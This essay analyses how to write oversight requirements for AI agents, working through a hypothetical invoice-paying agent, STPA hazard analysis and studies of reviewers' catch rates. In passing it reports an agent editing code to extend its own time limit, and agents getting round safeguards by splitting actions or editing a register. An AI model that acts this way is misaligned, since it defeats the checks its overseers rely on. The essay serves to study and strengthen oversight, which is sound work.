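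For AI agents, the intermediaries would be auditors, insurers and software suppliers. If a regulator named "one person approves every payment" as a safe harbour, an auditor might reject a company that set tight account limits and had two people check only the unusual payments, even if that company caught more errors. A list of failures carries less of this risk because it gives auditors no approved arrangement to insist on. This seems a better reason for negative wording than any in the theory of rules and standards.

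### Loopholes in a list

A drafter can only list failures that somebody has thought of. Suppose a fraudster emails the invoice company a forged invoice with new bank details for a real supplier. The agent has permission to update the supplier register, so it enters the new account and prepares a payment to it. The reviewer compares the payment with the forged invoice, finds that the details match and approves it. The short list for this deployment contains two faults, a missing approval and a missing invoice, and neither is present. The company could add a condition about who may edit the register, but only after learning that it needed one.

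Other loopholes exist even when the drafter has foreseen the problem. Korobkin describes a rule against noise above 100 decibels at night. Somebody can still play a stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, inches from a sleeping neighbour, even though they could easily close the window. The rule may also encourage people who would have played their music more quietly to turn it up to 99. Similarly, if a list disqualified any arrangement that gave the reviewer less than 50 seconds per payment, the invoice company could raise the reviewer's load from 400 invoices a day to 432, which allows exactly 50 seconds each, and pass with worse oversight than it has now.

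People can avoid a condition that depends on the size of an action by splitting the action. For example, if oversight is unacceptable when a payment above £10,000 leaves with only one approval, a company can pay an £18,000 invoice as two payments of £9,000 with one approval each. This can happen without the company intending it, because an agent that keeps running into a limit may find a way around it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which Sakana AI was testing an agent that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When experiments took too long, the agent should have made them faster, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A drafter who relies on numerical limits therefore has to consider how the agent, as well as the company, might get around them.

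Relabelling can get around conditions that depend on what an action is called. If every payment needs the reviewer's approval, the company could group a day's payments into one "batch" for the reviewer to approve with a single click. The ICO's *Key findings* on hiring does not count automatic yes/no screening questions, such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK, as decisions. An employer could similarly try to escape the rules on automated decisions by turning a suitability score into a long series of yes/no questions, though the regulator might well object that the software was still evaluating people.

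Kaplow accepts that specific wording can be a mistake where people are trying to evade the law, as with tax, because they can see exactly what the law doesn't cover. Some uncertainty may be useful in such cases. How much this matters for oversight depends on who deploys the agent. A company that bears the cost of its own wrong payments has less reason to exploit a gap in the requirements than one whose customers bear that cost.

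A list can also mislead people who aren't trying to evade it. An internal auditor at the invoice company checks the two conditions, finds neither and records that oversight is acceptable. The auditor has established only that two faults are absent, but when the finance director repeats the conclusion to the board, the board takes it to mean that the reviewer catches wrong payments. The company may then be slower to count how many of the four daily errors get through.

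A general duty backing up the list would in principle cover all of these cases, but that duty is itself a vague standard and has the weaknesses of one.

### Loopholes in a standard

People tend to read vague words in their own favour. Korobkin cites experiments in which people playing the plaintiff or the defendant read the same description of a lawsuit, and each side believed that the facts favoured it. At the invoice company, the finance director may sincerely believe that 54 seconds is enough to recognise a wrong payment, while an unpaid supplier sincerely believes that it is not, and the words "able to recognise" do not settle which of them is right.

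Vagueness can also make companies too careful. A company that fears a penalty might have two people read every invoice, even those for £20. Economists have tended to expect this over-compliance because people dislike risk. Korobkin argues that people also interpret vague standards in their own favour, so standards probably cause more violations and less excessive caution than economists expect.

The problem gets worse when an organisation judges its own compliance with the standard. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* summarises the best recent evidence, a review of recruitment in which more than 30 employers spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their software only supported people's decisions, but according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, their evidence indicated that the software was making those decisions in practice.

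One of its case studies shows how this happens. A recruitment tool labels each candidate red, amber or green, and gives the hiring manager access to the candidate's answers. The manager's training requires a review of every score, but in practice the manager concentrates on green candidates, looks at some amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the successful candidates receive a proper human assessment. An employer who looked only at how it chose its new staff could easily conclude that people were making the decisions.

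Because the employers did not think the rules on automated decisions applied, they had not put the required safeguards in place, although the ICO found that many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates. They have committed to acting on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026).

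The review was not an audit and did not examine what happened to candidates, so it cannot show how common the problem is or how much harm it does. It is also not evidence against positive wording in particular, because the test these employers misjudged when assessing themselves, "no meaningful human involvement", is a vague negative. A narrower condition, such as "the manager rejected a candidate without opening the answers", might have helped them. Software can record whether that happened, and the condition would have exposed the treatment of many red candidates, but not a manager who opened each file and read nothing.

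Organisations can also satisfy a standard on paper. The invoice company could adopt a policy that the reviewer "critically assesses" every payment, provide an hour of training and add a box for the reviewer to tick. An inspector who read the policy, the training record and 400 ticked boxes would find nothing wrong, even though the reviewer still had only 54 seconds for each payment. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a UK government survey of organisations using AI, in which 84% said they checked the outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The survey covered many uses of AI besides recruitment, but the recruitment review gives reason to doubt that such answers measure what people actually check.

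Hindsight can also distort how people apply vague standards. People overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it has happened. Korobkin suggests that judges may therefore apply standards too harshly after an accident. Suppose an agent sends £90,000 to the wrong account because of one wrong digit. An investigator who knows where to look will find the error immediately, and may decide that the reviewer could have recognised it or that the company should have allowed more time, even though the same investigator might have approved the arrangement a month earlier.

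The blame may then fall on the reviewer. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A rule fixed in advance gives the reviewer some protection, because the investigator has to check whether a stated condition was met at the time. Hindsight can still influence the rule itself, since people who write a new list after a scandal are likely to concentrate on the faults that caused it.

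### A rule with one disqualifying failure

Corporate accounting has long used a disqualifying condition. Under US rules that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of public companies must report on their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors in the accounts. They may not call those controls effective if there is even one "material weakness", however good the other controls are. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a significant error in time.

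The rule is written as a disqualifying condition, but "reasonable possibility" leaves a lot to the judgement of managers, who have a reason to prefer one answer.

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had to correct published accounts containing errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had reported a control weakness during the period when the accounts were wrong, and the share fell over time. The others had let investors believe their controls were effective. Larger companies and those that needed to raise outside money were less likely to report the problem.

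A later study, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015), suggests one reason. After companies corrected their accounts, shareholder lawsuits and the departure of managers and auditors were more likely at those that had reported their weaknesses beforehand. A prior report makes it hard for managers to claim later that they did not know. The study found no sign that companies faced worse consequences for having failed to report.

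These studies cover only companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong, so they do not show how often companies in general miss a weakness. Some managers may also not have known about theirs. The studies do show that writing a requirement as a disqualifying failure does not get the failure reported. If the invoice company had to switch off its agent whenever it found that a payment could go out without approval, the finance director would have a reason not to look hard. An outside inspector could still find that fault by trying to send a payment, which is easier than establishing a "reasonable possibility" of significant error. The accounting evidence is therefore most worrying for conditions that are vague and assessed by the company itself.

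No study seems to have directly compared positive standards with lists of failures for AI agents. Such a study could ask some inspectors to apply a standard and others a list to the same deployments, then compare their verdicts with the number of harmful actions the overseers caught. Without one, the choice rests on evidence from recruitment, accounting and other fields that involved a different kind of system or no AI.

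### The case for positive standards

Supporters of positive standards can argue that a list of checkable faults directs attention to the wrong things. Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, set out four components of effective oversight for agents:

- adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do;
- sufficient observation of its actions;
- meaningful control over how it behaves;
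- timely intervention when it fails.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is little use to people who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders tended to emphasise intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. A drafter who wants easily checked conditions might well make the same choice, and write several conditions about buttons but none about whether people understand the agent's work.

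For example, a list might disqualify an agent that keeps no complete record of its actions. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The record ran to 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at about 240 words a minute. The system would meet the condition because it kept the record, but a reviewer with 54 seconds would learn almost nothing from it.

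In a subtler case from their fieldwork in a biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers noticed the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. An invoice agent could similarly choose the right account by copying the supplier's last payment without reading the new invoice. Every payment would be correct until a supplier changed banks. A condition based on wrong payments would not reveal the shortcut until a payment had gone wrong, but a standard requiring sufficient observation might lead the company to check how the agent chose the account.

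Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, divide the overseer's task more finely. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must be able to act, which includes having the authority and the skill, and an intervention must be feasible at that moment. The invoice reviewer has the supplier's invoice on the screen, so the information is available. But in 54 seconds the reviewer may not notice a changed account number, and without training may not realise that a sudden change of bank is a common sign of fraud. A list that covered only whether the screen shows the invoice would miss both of these failures.

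The framework also includes a template for documenting an oversight arrangement, which Gaube and colleagues tried out on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other. A condition such as "nobody is responsible for oversight" would have missed this problem.

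These frameworks have limits as requirements. The words "adequate", "sufficient", "meaningful" and "timely" in the four components leave open how much is enough, which an inspector needs to know. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that legal oversight requirements are difficult to turn into testable criteria. Neither work measured whether arrangements that follow its framework catch more errors. A drafter can also invert either framework to derive disqualifying conditions. For example, the list could include two overseers who each rely on the other.

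A deeper objection comes from the study of industrial and medical safety. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) contrasts two ideas of safety. Safety-I means that as few things as possible go wrong, so people investigate failures and remove their causes. Safety-II means that as many things as possible go right, so people study how everyday work succeeds under changing conditions. On this view, avoiding the listed failures is not the same as being able to succeed. Work usually goes well because people adjust to circumstances that no procedure covers, and an investigator who looks only at failures will not see those adjustments.

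The invoice reviewer might have learned that three suppliers often change their bank details, and so rushes through the simple invoices to have time to phone those three. The calls aren't required by any policy and wouldn't appear on any list. If the company raised the load to 432 invoices a day, the calls might stop and more errors might get through, even though no condition on the list had changed.

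Leveson (2020) replies in *Safety III* that the description of Safety-I is a caricature. Safety engineers have long analysed how a system should work and designed hazards out of it before an accident happened. A list of disqualifying conditions can come from that kind of analysis as well as from past accidents.

A reviewer who approves payments to familiar suppliers without reading them is adjusting to the workload too, and those payments may all be correct for months. Someone studying how the work normally goes right could mistake this for skill. To tell the two reviewers apart, the company would need to know what each does when a payment is wrong.

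The company could find out by placing known errors among the payments and counting how many the reviewer stops. This measures an ability, as Safety-II recommends, but a drafter can still put it on a list by making oversight unacceptable if the reviewer misses more than a stated share of the errors. If the extra load ended the phone calls and the reviewer began to miss more of the changed bank details, the company could fail this condition even if nobody had listed phone calls or known about them.

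## Finding the disqualifying conditions by hazard analysis

The forged invoice with new bank details got past the invoice company's list because nobody writing the list had thought of that fault. Engineers who design aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have a similar problem, so they use hazard analysis, a family of methods for working out in advance how a system could cause harm. One of these methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), suits oversight well because it covers people, software and managers in a single model. It builds on the accident theory of Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who defended traditional safety engineering against Safety-II.

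The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides hazard analysis into four steps. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and then works out what could cause each of them. Disqualifying conditions come from these causes, so a drafter who wants them needs all four steps.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. The invoice company might start with two losses and three hazards:

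- L1: the company loses money that it cannot recover.
- L2: a supplier goes without money that the company owes it.
- H1: the company pays the wrong payee or the wrong amount, which can lead to L1 and L2.
- H2: the company pays the same invoice twice, which can lead to L1.
- H3: the company leaves a valid invoice unpaid past its due date, which can lead to L2.

The duplicate payment has its own entry because the positive standard drafted earlier for this deployment would have let it through.

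Beginners often list causes instead of hazards. Leveson and Thomas give the example "operator is distracted", and the reviewer's 54 seconds per payment would be another. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazards are supposed to define it. Similarly, a drafter who wrote "the company pays invoices without meaningful oversight" would still have to decide what "meaningful" means, as anyone applying the UK's Article 22A does. As a rule of thumb, Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than seven to ten hazards.

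Negating each hazard gives a requirement on the whole system. Together, these requirements mean that the company must pay each valid invoice once, on time, to the right payee and in the right amount. A requirement can also cover what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For instance, if the company pays the wrong payee, somebody must notice and try to recover the money.

### The control structure

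A controller is a person, team or program that makes decisions to achieve a goal and directs something below it. Its commands are control actions, and the information it gets back is feedback. The invoice company has at least three controllers.

| Controller | Control actions | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Sets the reviewer's workload and the agent's permissions | Reviewer and agent | Monthly comparison of payments with invoices |
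| Reviewer | Approve, halt | Agent and its payments | Approval screen with the invoice, the proposed payment and the agent's summary |
| Agent | Prepares payments, updates the supplier register | Payment system and register | Invoices, emails and register entries |

"Approve" releases one payment to the bank. "Halt" stops the agent until the reviewer lifts the halt, and recalls any approved payment that the bank has not yet settled. The table shows only that these commands exist, not that anyone will give them at the right moment or that the software will obey them.

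Drawing the structure can expose a flaw before the rest of the analysis. Here the agent can change a supplier's bank details, but the reviewer receives no feedback about such changes. The agent reports in its summary that the account matches the register, but any account it had just entered there would match.

Leveson and Thomas also describe how to search for gaps of this kind. For each of a controller's responsibilities, the analyst writes down what the controller needs to know and where that information would come from. The reviewer is responsible for blocking payments to accounts that do not belong to the supplier, and so needs to know who owns the account. The reviewer could learn this from a phone call to a number already on file or from a history of bank details that the agent cannot edit, but the company's screen provides neither.

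Such gaps seem to be common in software. Google, whose engineers use STPA to prevent outages, found that most developers design the control path thoughtfully but spend less time, if any, on the feedback path. When Google introduces STPA to new teams, it frequently finds missing or inadequate feedback.

### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context, again assuming that conditions are bad enough. It can take four forms:

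- the controller does not give the action when it is needed;
- the controller gives it when it is unsafe;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or out of order;
- the controller stops it too soon or applies it too long.

For every control action, the analyst asks whether each form could lead to a hazard. The results for the reviewer's two actions might look like this.

| Type | Approve | Halt |
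|---|---|---|
| Not given | Reviewer does not approve a correct payment that is due that day (H3) | Reviewer does not halt the agent while it is preparing payments to a wrong account (H1) |
| Given when unsafe | Reviewer approves a payment after the supplier's bank details changed without a check (H1). Reviewer approves a payment for an invoice that the company has already paid (H2) | Reviewer halts the agent when its payments are correct and invoices are due that day (H3) |
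| Too early, too late or out of order | Reviewer approves a payment before the supplier has answered a query about the amount (H1) | Reviewer halts the agent only after the bank has settled a wrong payment (H1) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable, because approval is a single click | Reviewer lifts the halt before anyone has corrected the fault (H1). Reviewer keeps the agent stopped after the fault is gone and invoices fall due (H3) |

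A well-formed entry has five parts. The one about bank details breaks down as follows.

| Who acts | Type | Action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | gives | approval of a payment | after the supplier's bank details changed without a check | H1 |

The context is essential because approving a payment is usually correct. The context has to describe the actual situation. "The reviewer approves a payment, wrongly believing that the account is genuine" is a poor entry because the belief is a cause, and causes belong to the next step. "The reviewer approves a payment and the company loses £90,000" is also poor because it gives the result but omits the circumstances that made approval a mistake.

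Leveson and Thomas would keep the bank-details entry even though the software already bars payments to accounts missing from the register. STPA is a worst-case method, and a safeguard may not work as its designers intended. In this example, the agent can get around the safeguard by editing the register.

Drafters who prefer positive standards can also use the method, because each entry inverts into a constraint on the controller. A missing action becomes a duty to act, such as "the reviewer must halt the agent while it is preparing payments to a wrong account". A late action becomes a deadline, such as "the reviewer must halt the agent before the bank settles a wrong payment". An action given at the wrong moment becomes a prohibition, which the drafter can easily reword as a positive requirement. "The reviewer must not approve a payment after an unchecked change of bank details" means much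 the same as "somebody must check any change of bank details before the reviewer approves a payment". Where a constraint needs a number, such as how many seconds count as late, the examples in the *STPA Handbook* give only "TBD" (to be determined).

### From a bad act to a bad arrangement

The unsafe control actions in the table would make poor disqualifying conditions because each is a single bad act. If oversight became unacceptable whenever the reviewer approved a payment after an unchecked change of bank details, one such approval in a year would disqualify a good arrangement, while a bad one would pass until it happened. The reviewer would also be blamed for approving the payment, despite having no way to see the change.

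A disqualifying condition should describe an arrangement that makes such acts likely or hides them. To find it, the drafter has to ask why the reviewer would approve the payment. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts the possible causes by where the problem starts. The controller may decide badly despite having correct information, or the information itself may be wrong or missing. The controller may also act correctly and still fail, because the command does not reach the controlled process as intended or because the process receives it and does something else.

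For the unchecked bank details, the four kinds of cause lead to four different conditions.

| Where the trouble starts | Scenario | Oversight is unacceptable if... |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's decision | The screen shows the unchecked change, but phoning the supplier would put the reviewer behind for the day | the reviewer has no time set aside for checking changed bank details |
| The feedback | The agent has updated the register, and the reviewer sees only the agent's summary that the account matches | the screen shows no record of the supplier's bank details that is independent of the agent |
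| The path from reviewer to payment system | The reviewer withholds approval, but a colleague approves the day's payments as a group | someone else's approval can release a payment that the reviewer is holding |
| The payment system | No approval arrives, but the bank pays under an old standing instruction | a payment can leave the company's account without approval |

The company's list already had the condition on payments leaving without approval. The other three are new, and an inspector could check for any of them even on a day when every payment was correct. The list's remaining condition, that the screen must show the supplier's invoice, also concerns feedback, but it would not help the reviewer detect a forged invoice. An independent record would help, because it would show the reviewer that the account had changed the day before.

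The drafter still has to word the new conditions carefully. The condition is useless if the agent can write to the "independent" record, so the text might need to specify a record that the agent has no permission to change. The positive version would require the screen to show the history of the supplier's bank details from such a record.

The late halt needs the same treatment, and here the causes are mostly delays. A halt prevents the loss only if

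> time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect < time until the bank settles

Suppose the bank settles a payment two hours after approval. The reviewer takes 20 minutes to notice the mistake, getting the finance director's permission for a halt takes 90 minutes, and recalling the money takes another 5. The halt works with five minutes to spare. If a meeting delays the director by ten minutes, the halt fails even though everybody has followed the company's procedure. A suitable disqualifying condition would be that the reviewer needs permission to halt the agent and cannot normally get it before the bank settles. If the company discovers wrong payments only in its monthly comparison, a halt will come too late however quickly people decide.

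A 2021 outage at Google shows how long a bad arrangement can last before it causes a failure. One of Google's programs automatically reduced the computing resources reserved for services that were not using them. According to Google, the program received a figure that was far too low for an important service and calculated a drastic cut. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene if it was wrong, but it did not notify anyone that the cut was pending. It then applied the cut, which caused a significant outage.

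In principle, that waiting period gave people ample time to intervene. The unsafe act happened at the end, but an inspector could have found the fault at any time by asking who received notice of pending cuts. The same condition would suit an invoice agent that sends payments automatically after a day unless somebody objects. Its oversight is unacceptable if nobody receives notice of pending payments.

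### What analyses of AI systems have found

Researchers have recently applied STPA to AI agents, mostly to agents that AI companies use internally. Many of the faults they found were in the organisation around the AI model.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the four steps to a deployment for which other researchers had sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It examined four unsafe control actions in detail and traced them to technical, human, operational and organisational causes. In one scenario, the staff responsible for shutting down a deployment lack the authority to do it when research managers object. In another, a command fails because of a software bug, and nothing in the system confirms whether it worked.

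The invoice company could use both causes by treating oversight as unacceptable if a manager can overrule a halt to meet a payment deadline, or if the reviewer cannot confirm that a halt has taken effect. The earlier safety case was only a sketch, so a longer analysis unsurprisingly found more. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods to study coding agents inside an AI company. They had no access to a real company's operations, so they constructed a generic company from public documents and some assumptions of their own.

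To examine responsibilities, they used a method in which the analyst reads the plan for a system and records what is missing. They found about 50 points where the published arrangements were incomplete or inconsistent. Four actions, including pausing or restricting a model and reporting incidents to the regulator, had no named person or team to carry them out. The documents named someone who could authorise a temporary deployment before an audit was complete, but no one who could scale a deployment back. The companies may well have such people, but an outsider cannot verify this, which is itself a problem for an inspector. The invoice company would have the same gap if its policy read "the agent may be suspended if errors increase" without naming who decides.

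The STPA part of the study covered delay. In one entry, the safety team shuts down an agent only after it has produced harmful output. The causes include a slow decision procedure and a warning that gets stuck in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues modelled an arrangement in which a person looked at flagged activity about 30 minutes after the agent had finished. If the invoice reviewer took 30 minutes instead of 20 to notice a wrong payment, the halt would take effect after 125 minutes, five minutes after the bank had settled the payment.

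The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, comes from Erik Hollnagel, a proponent of Safety-II. Analysts use it to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident without anything breaking. Carlucci and colleagues describe how safeguards could erode over weeks and months as staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove alert rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review rules while the agent's output grows. Each adjustment may be reasonable, but staff make them all under the same pressures, and together they weaken the safeguards. Replacing the agent's model can open a gap overnight if staff tuned the monitoring to the old model.

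They also note that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code tends to confirm what the agent intended instead of judging the code independently. They expect this to affect careful reviewers too. The invoice reviewer is in a similar position when reading the agent's summary, so showing an independent record beside the summary might not be enough if the reviewer reads the summary first.

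Gradual erosion of oversight is hard to express as a fault that is either present or absent on the day of an inspection. A drafter could instead write that oversight is unacceptable if the agent's model, permissions or workload have changed substantially since anyone last checked that the reviewer could cope. Carlucci and colleagues suggest evidence that an auditor could request, including the number and age of exceptions, the volume of the agent's work relative to the reviewers' capacity, and the time from an alert to an intervention.

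They did not show that any of these patterns occurs in practice, which would require data that only the companies have. But they discarded one pattern that proved unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, so the method can apparently rule out some of the worries an analyst starts with.

Drafters who get stuck on the causes can use the prompts in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). The prompts link characteristics of AI to general ways people lose control of a system. They cover the controller's decision-making, its beliefs about what it controls, the controlled process, and the sensors, actuators and delays in between. They address one simple kind of control structure, which roughly fits the invoice company's single reviewer and single agent. They do not fully cover systems with several AI agents or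 no single controller.

### How much STPA finds compared with other methods

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly start from things that break. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each component of a system could fail and estimate how probable and severe each failure would be. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, considers it excellent for finding cases where one broken part can make a whole system fail. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the failures that could have produced it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts look for deviations from the intended behaviour at defined points in a process.

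In the forged-invoice case, nothing failed in this sense, because the agent acted within its permissions and the payment matched the invoice. An analyst who checked the components one by one could easily miss the danger. But analysts have extended FMEA to human errors, and someone using that version might ask what would happen if the reviewer approved a forged invoice.

Thomas gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. As the craft descended, its legs unfolded and vibrated. Sensors in its feet registered the vibration, the computer processed this as a landing and shut down the engines, and the craft hit the surface at about 80 km/h. Every part had behaved as specified. According to Thomas, the safety assessment had relied on failure-based methods, including fault trees, and did not identify that the software lacked a requirement to keep the engines on unless there was an active indication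 of landing.

The method's developers make strong claims for it. *An STPA Primer* (2013), an early tutorial, states that STPA finds all the causes that other techniques find, and more, and refers to experiments and industrial projects in support. Thomas lists 14 applications of the more structured search for causes, in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and cars, and reports that every one revealed critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. But analysts who examine a system a second time will often find something new, whatever method they use. A more convincing test would give separate teams the same system and the same number of hours, have each use a different method, and compare their results with the faults that later emerged.

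Google has released figures on what its analyses cost. Mylius cites a pilot study published in 2021. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) reports on the analysis of a system for road disruptions. A 2025 talk at the engineering conference SREcon describes this system as publishing road closures on Google Maps. Google summarises its experience with some of its most complex systems.

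| Google's analysis | Effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on the reliability of a service | Two engineers, part-time, for five months | Defects whose earlier discovery would likely have prevented at least four major incidents |
| Road disruptions system | 26 engineer hours | Seven critical design flaws |
| Several highly complex systems | Weeks of engineers' time per analysis | Hundreds of scenarios with a wide range of impacts |

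The road disruptions result is the most informative because Google had already approved the design and was ready to ship it. Its normal review had therefore missed all seven flaws, which STPA found in less than four hours each. But there was no comparison group, and new reviewers might have found some of the flaws with another 26 hours of careful review. The pilot's figure also depends on a judgement about what would have happened if engineers had known of the defects earlier. All three results come from people who use and promote the method, and Google may be less likely to publicise an analysis that found nothing.

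The evidence probably justifies trying STPA at the invoice company. An analysis the size of the road disruptions analysis would take one trained person less than a week, and the company's system is much simpler than most of Google's. But there isn't enough evidence to assume that the resulting list would be complete.

### What the analysis leaves undecided

The results depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which expose an analyst's judgements to inspection but do not eliminate them. Thomas reports that the more structured search for causes reduces dependence on the analyst but takes longer to teach. Google found that people made a solid start in a two-day workshop but needed more time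 and expert guidance to draw a useful control structure.

Understanding people matters as much as understanding the method. Harrington warns that analysts without training in human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits should shape design, may miss critical interactions between people and machines. In Harrington's example, a nurse at a Tennessee hospital gave a patient the wrong drug in 2017, and the patient died. The drug-dispensing cabinet had gone through hazard analysis and the nurse had years of training, but nobody had given the same attention to the conditions in which the nurse used the cabinet. The unit was understaffed, and the nurse was covering several urgent tasks. An analyst at the invoice company could make the same mistake by studying the approval screen closely and ignoring the reviewer's workload. The company could reduce this risk by involving the reviewer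 and by having two people do the analysis separately before they compare results.

The lists also become long. The reviewer's two control actions produced nine entries, and checking each for the four kinds of cause would give 36 sets of scenarios. If the finance director's two actions and the agent's two actions produced similar numbers, there would be 27 entries and 108 sets. The number of separate conditions would be much smaller because many of these sets share a cause. For example, too little time could explain several of the reviewer's mistakes. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to propose and group scenarios, but they caution that this can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

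A long list can also be incomplete. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe control action belongs to one of them, but an analyst can still miss actions of any type. If the invoice company had left the supplier register out of its control structure, it might never have thought of the unchecked bank details. None of the three hazards chosen at the start covers the agent sending one supplier's bank details to another, so an analyst could work through every control action without looking for it. The method provides a partial remedy. If an analyst notices a dangerous action that doesn't lead to any listed hazard, a hazard is probably missing.

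The basic method does not rank its results by probability. The *STPA Handbook* defends this on the grounds that nobody knows the probabilities early in a design, that people are very bad at estimating the likelihood of unusual events, and that real projects have often wrongly dismissed plausible hazards as extremely unlikely. These are good reasons to keep a scenario in the analysis, but weaker reasons to put it in a list where any single item can stop a deployment. Every entry links to a hazard and every hazard to a loss, so a drafter can at least prioritise the worst consequences, as Mylius suggests. The guide from VTT, a Finnish research institute, treats prioritisation as an extension to the method.

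Ranking the invoice company's conditions by consequences would not help much, since nearly all of them concern payments to the wrong account. The company would also need to know how often each fault leads a reviewer to approve a wrong payment. STPA can identify lack of time as a cause, but it cannot show whether 54 seconds is too short.

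## Setting thresholds from evidence on how human reviewers fail

The invoice company needs evidence about reviewers to decide which of its candidate conditions indicate failed oversight and where to set any numerical thresholds. The most direct evidence is the catch rate, the share of an agent's harmful or wrong actions that the overseer detects in time. A condition such as too little time per payment belongs on the list if catch rates tend to be low when it is present, or if it makes a good catch rate impossible.

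### How many errors people catch

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a mistake that made the supplied automatic checks fail in two, and contained a "silent" defect that passed those checks in the other two. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result.

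Participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so idleness does not explain the misses. Their extra work often could not have revealed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code for totalling a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases. In five of those they did not recognise the defect, and in four more they recognised it but failed to fix it.

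In 34 of 43 failed cases, participants still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The invoice company therefore learns little from a reviewer's confidence, or from a log showing that the reviewer opened the invoice and scrolled through it. The 39% figure is a less reliable guide, since the share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and at least one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

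A much larger trial produced a much lower figure. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its users' permission before running commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a second program checks each action and blocks the risky ones, the default for most subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

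Anthropic sells the product and was justifying a change to it. The testers also worked in a test environment with no project of their own to protect, and someone guarding an employer's money might review actions more carefully. But the trial measured whether people stop a harmful action when they see one, which is what a drafter needs to know, and it had far more participants than the other studies of agents.

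People without a software background did better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). They supervised an assistant through 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Some of those actions were hardly errors, though. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the call.

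Seven bad actions in 18 is also a far higher rate than the 1% at the invoice company, and people tend to miss things more often when they are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The two settings also differed in other ways, but the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic even though they thought the patients there were real.

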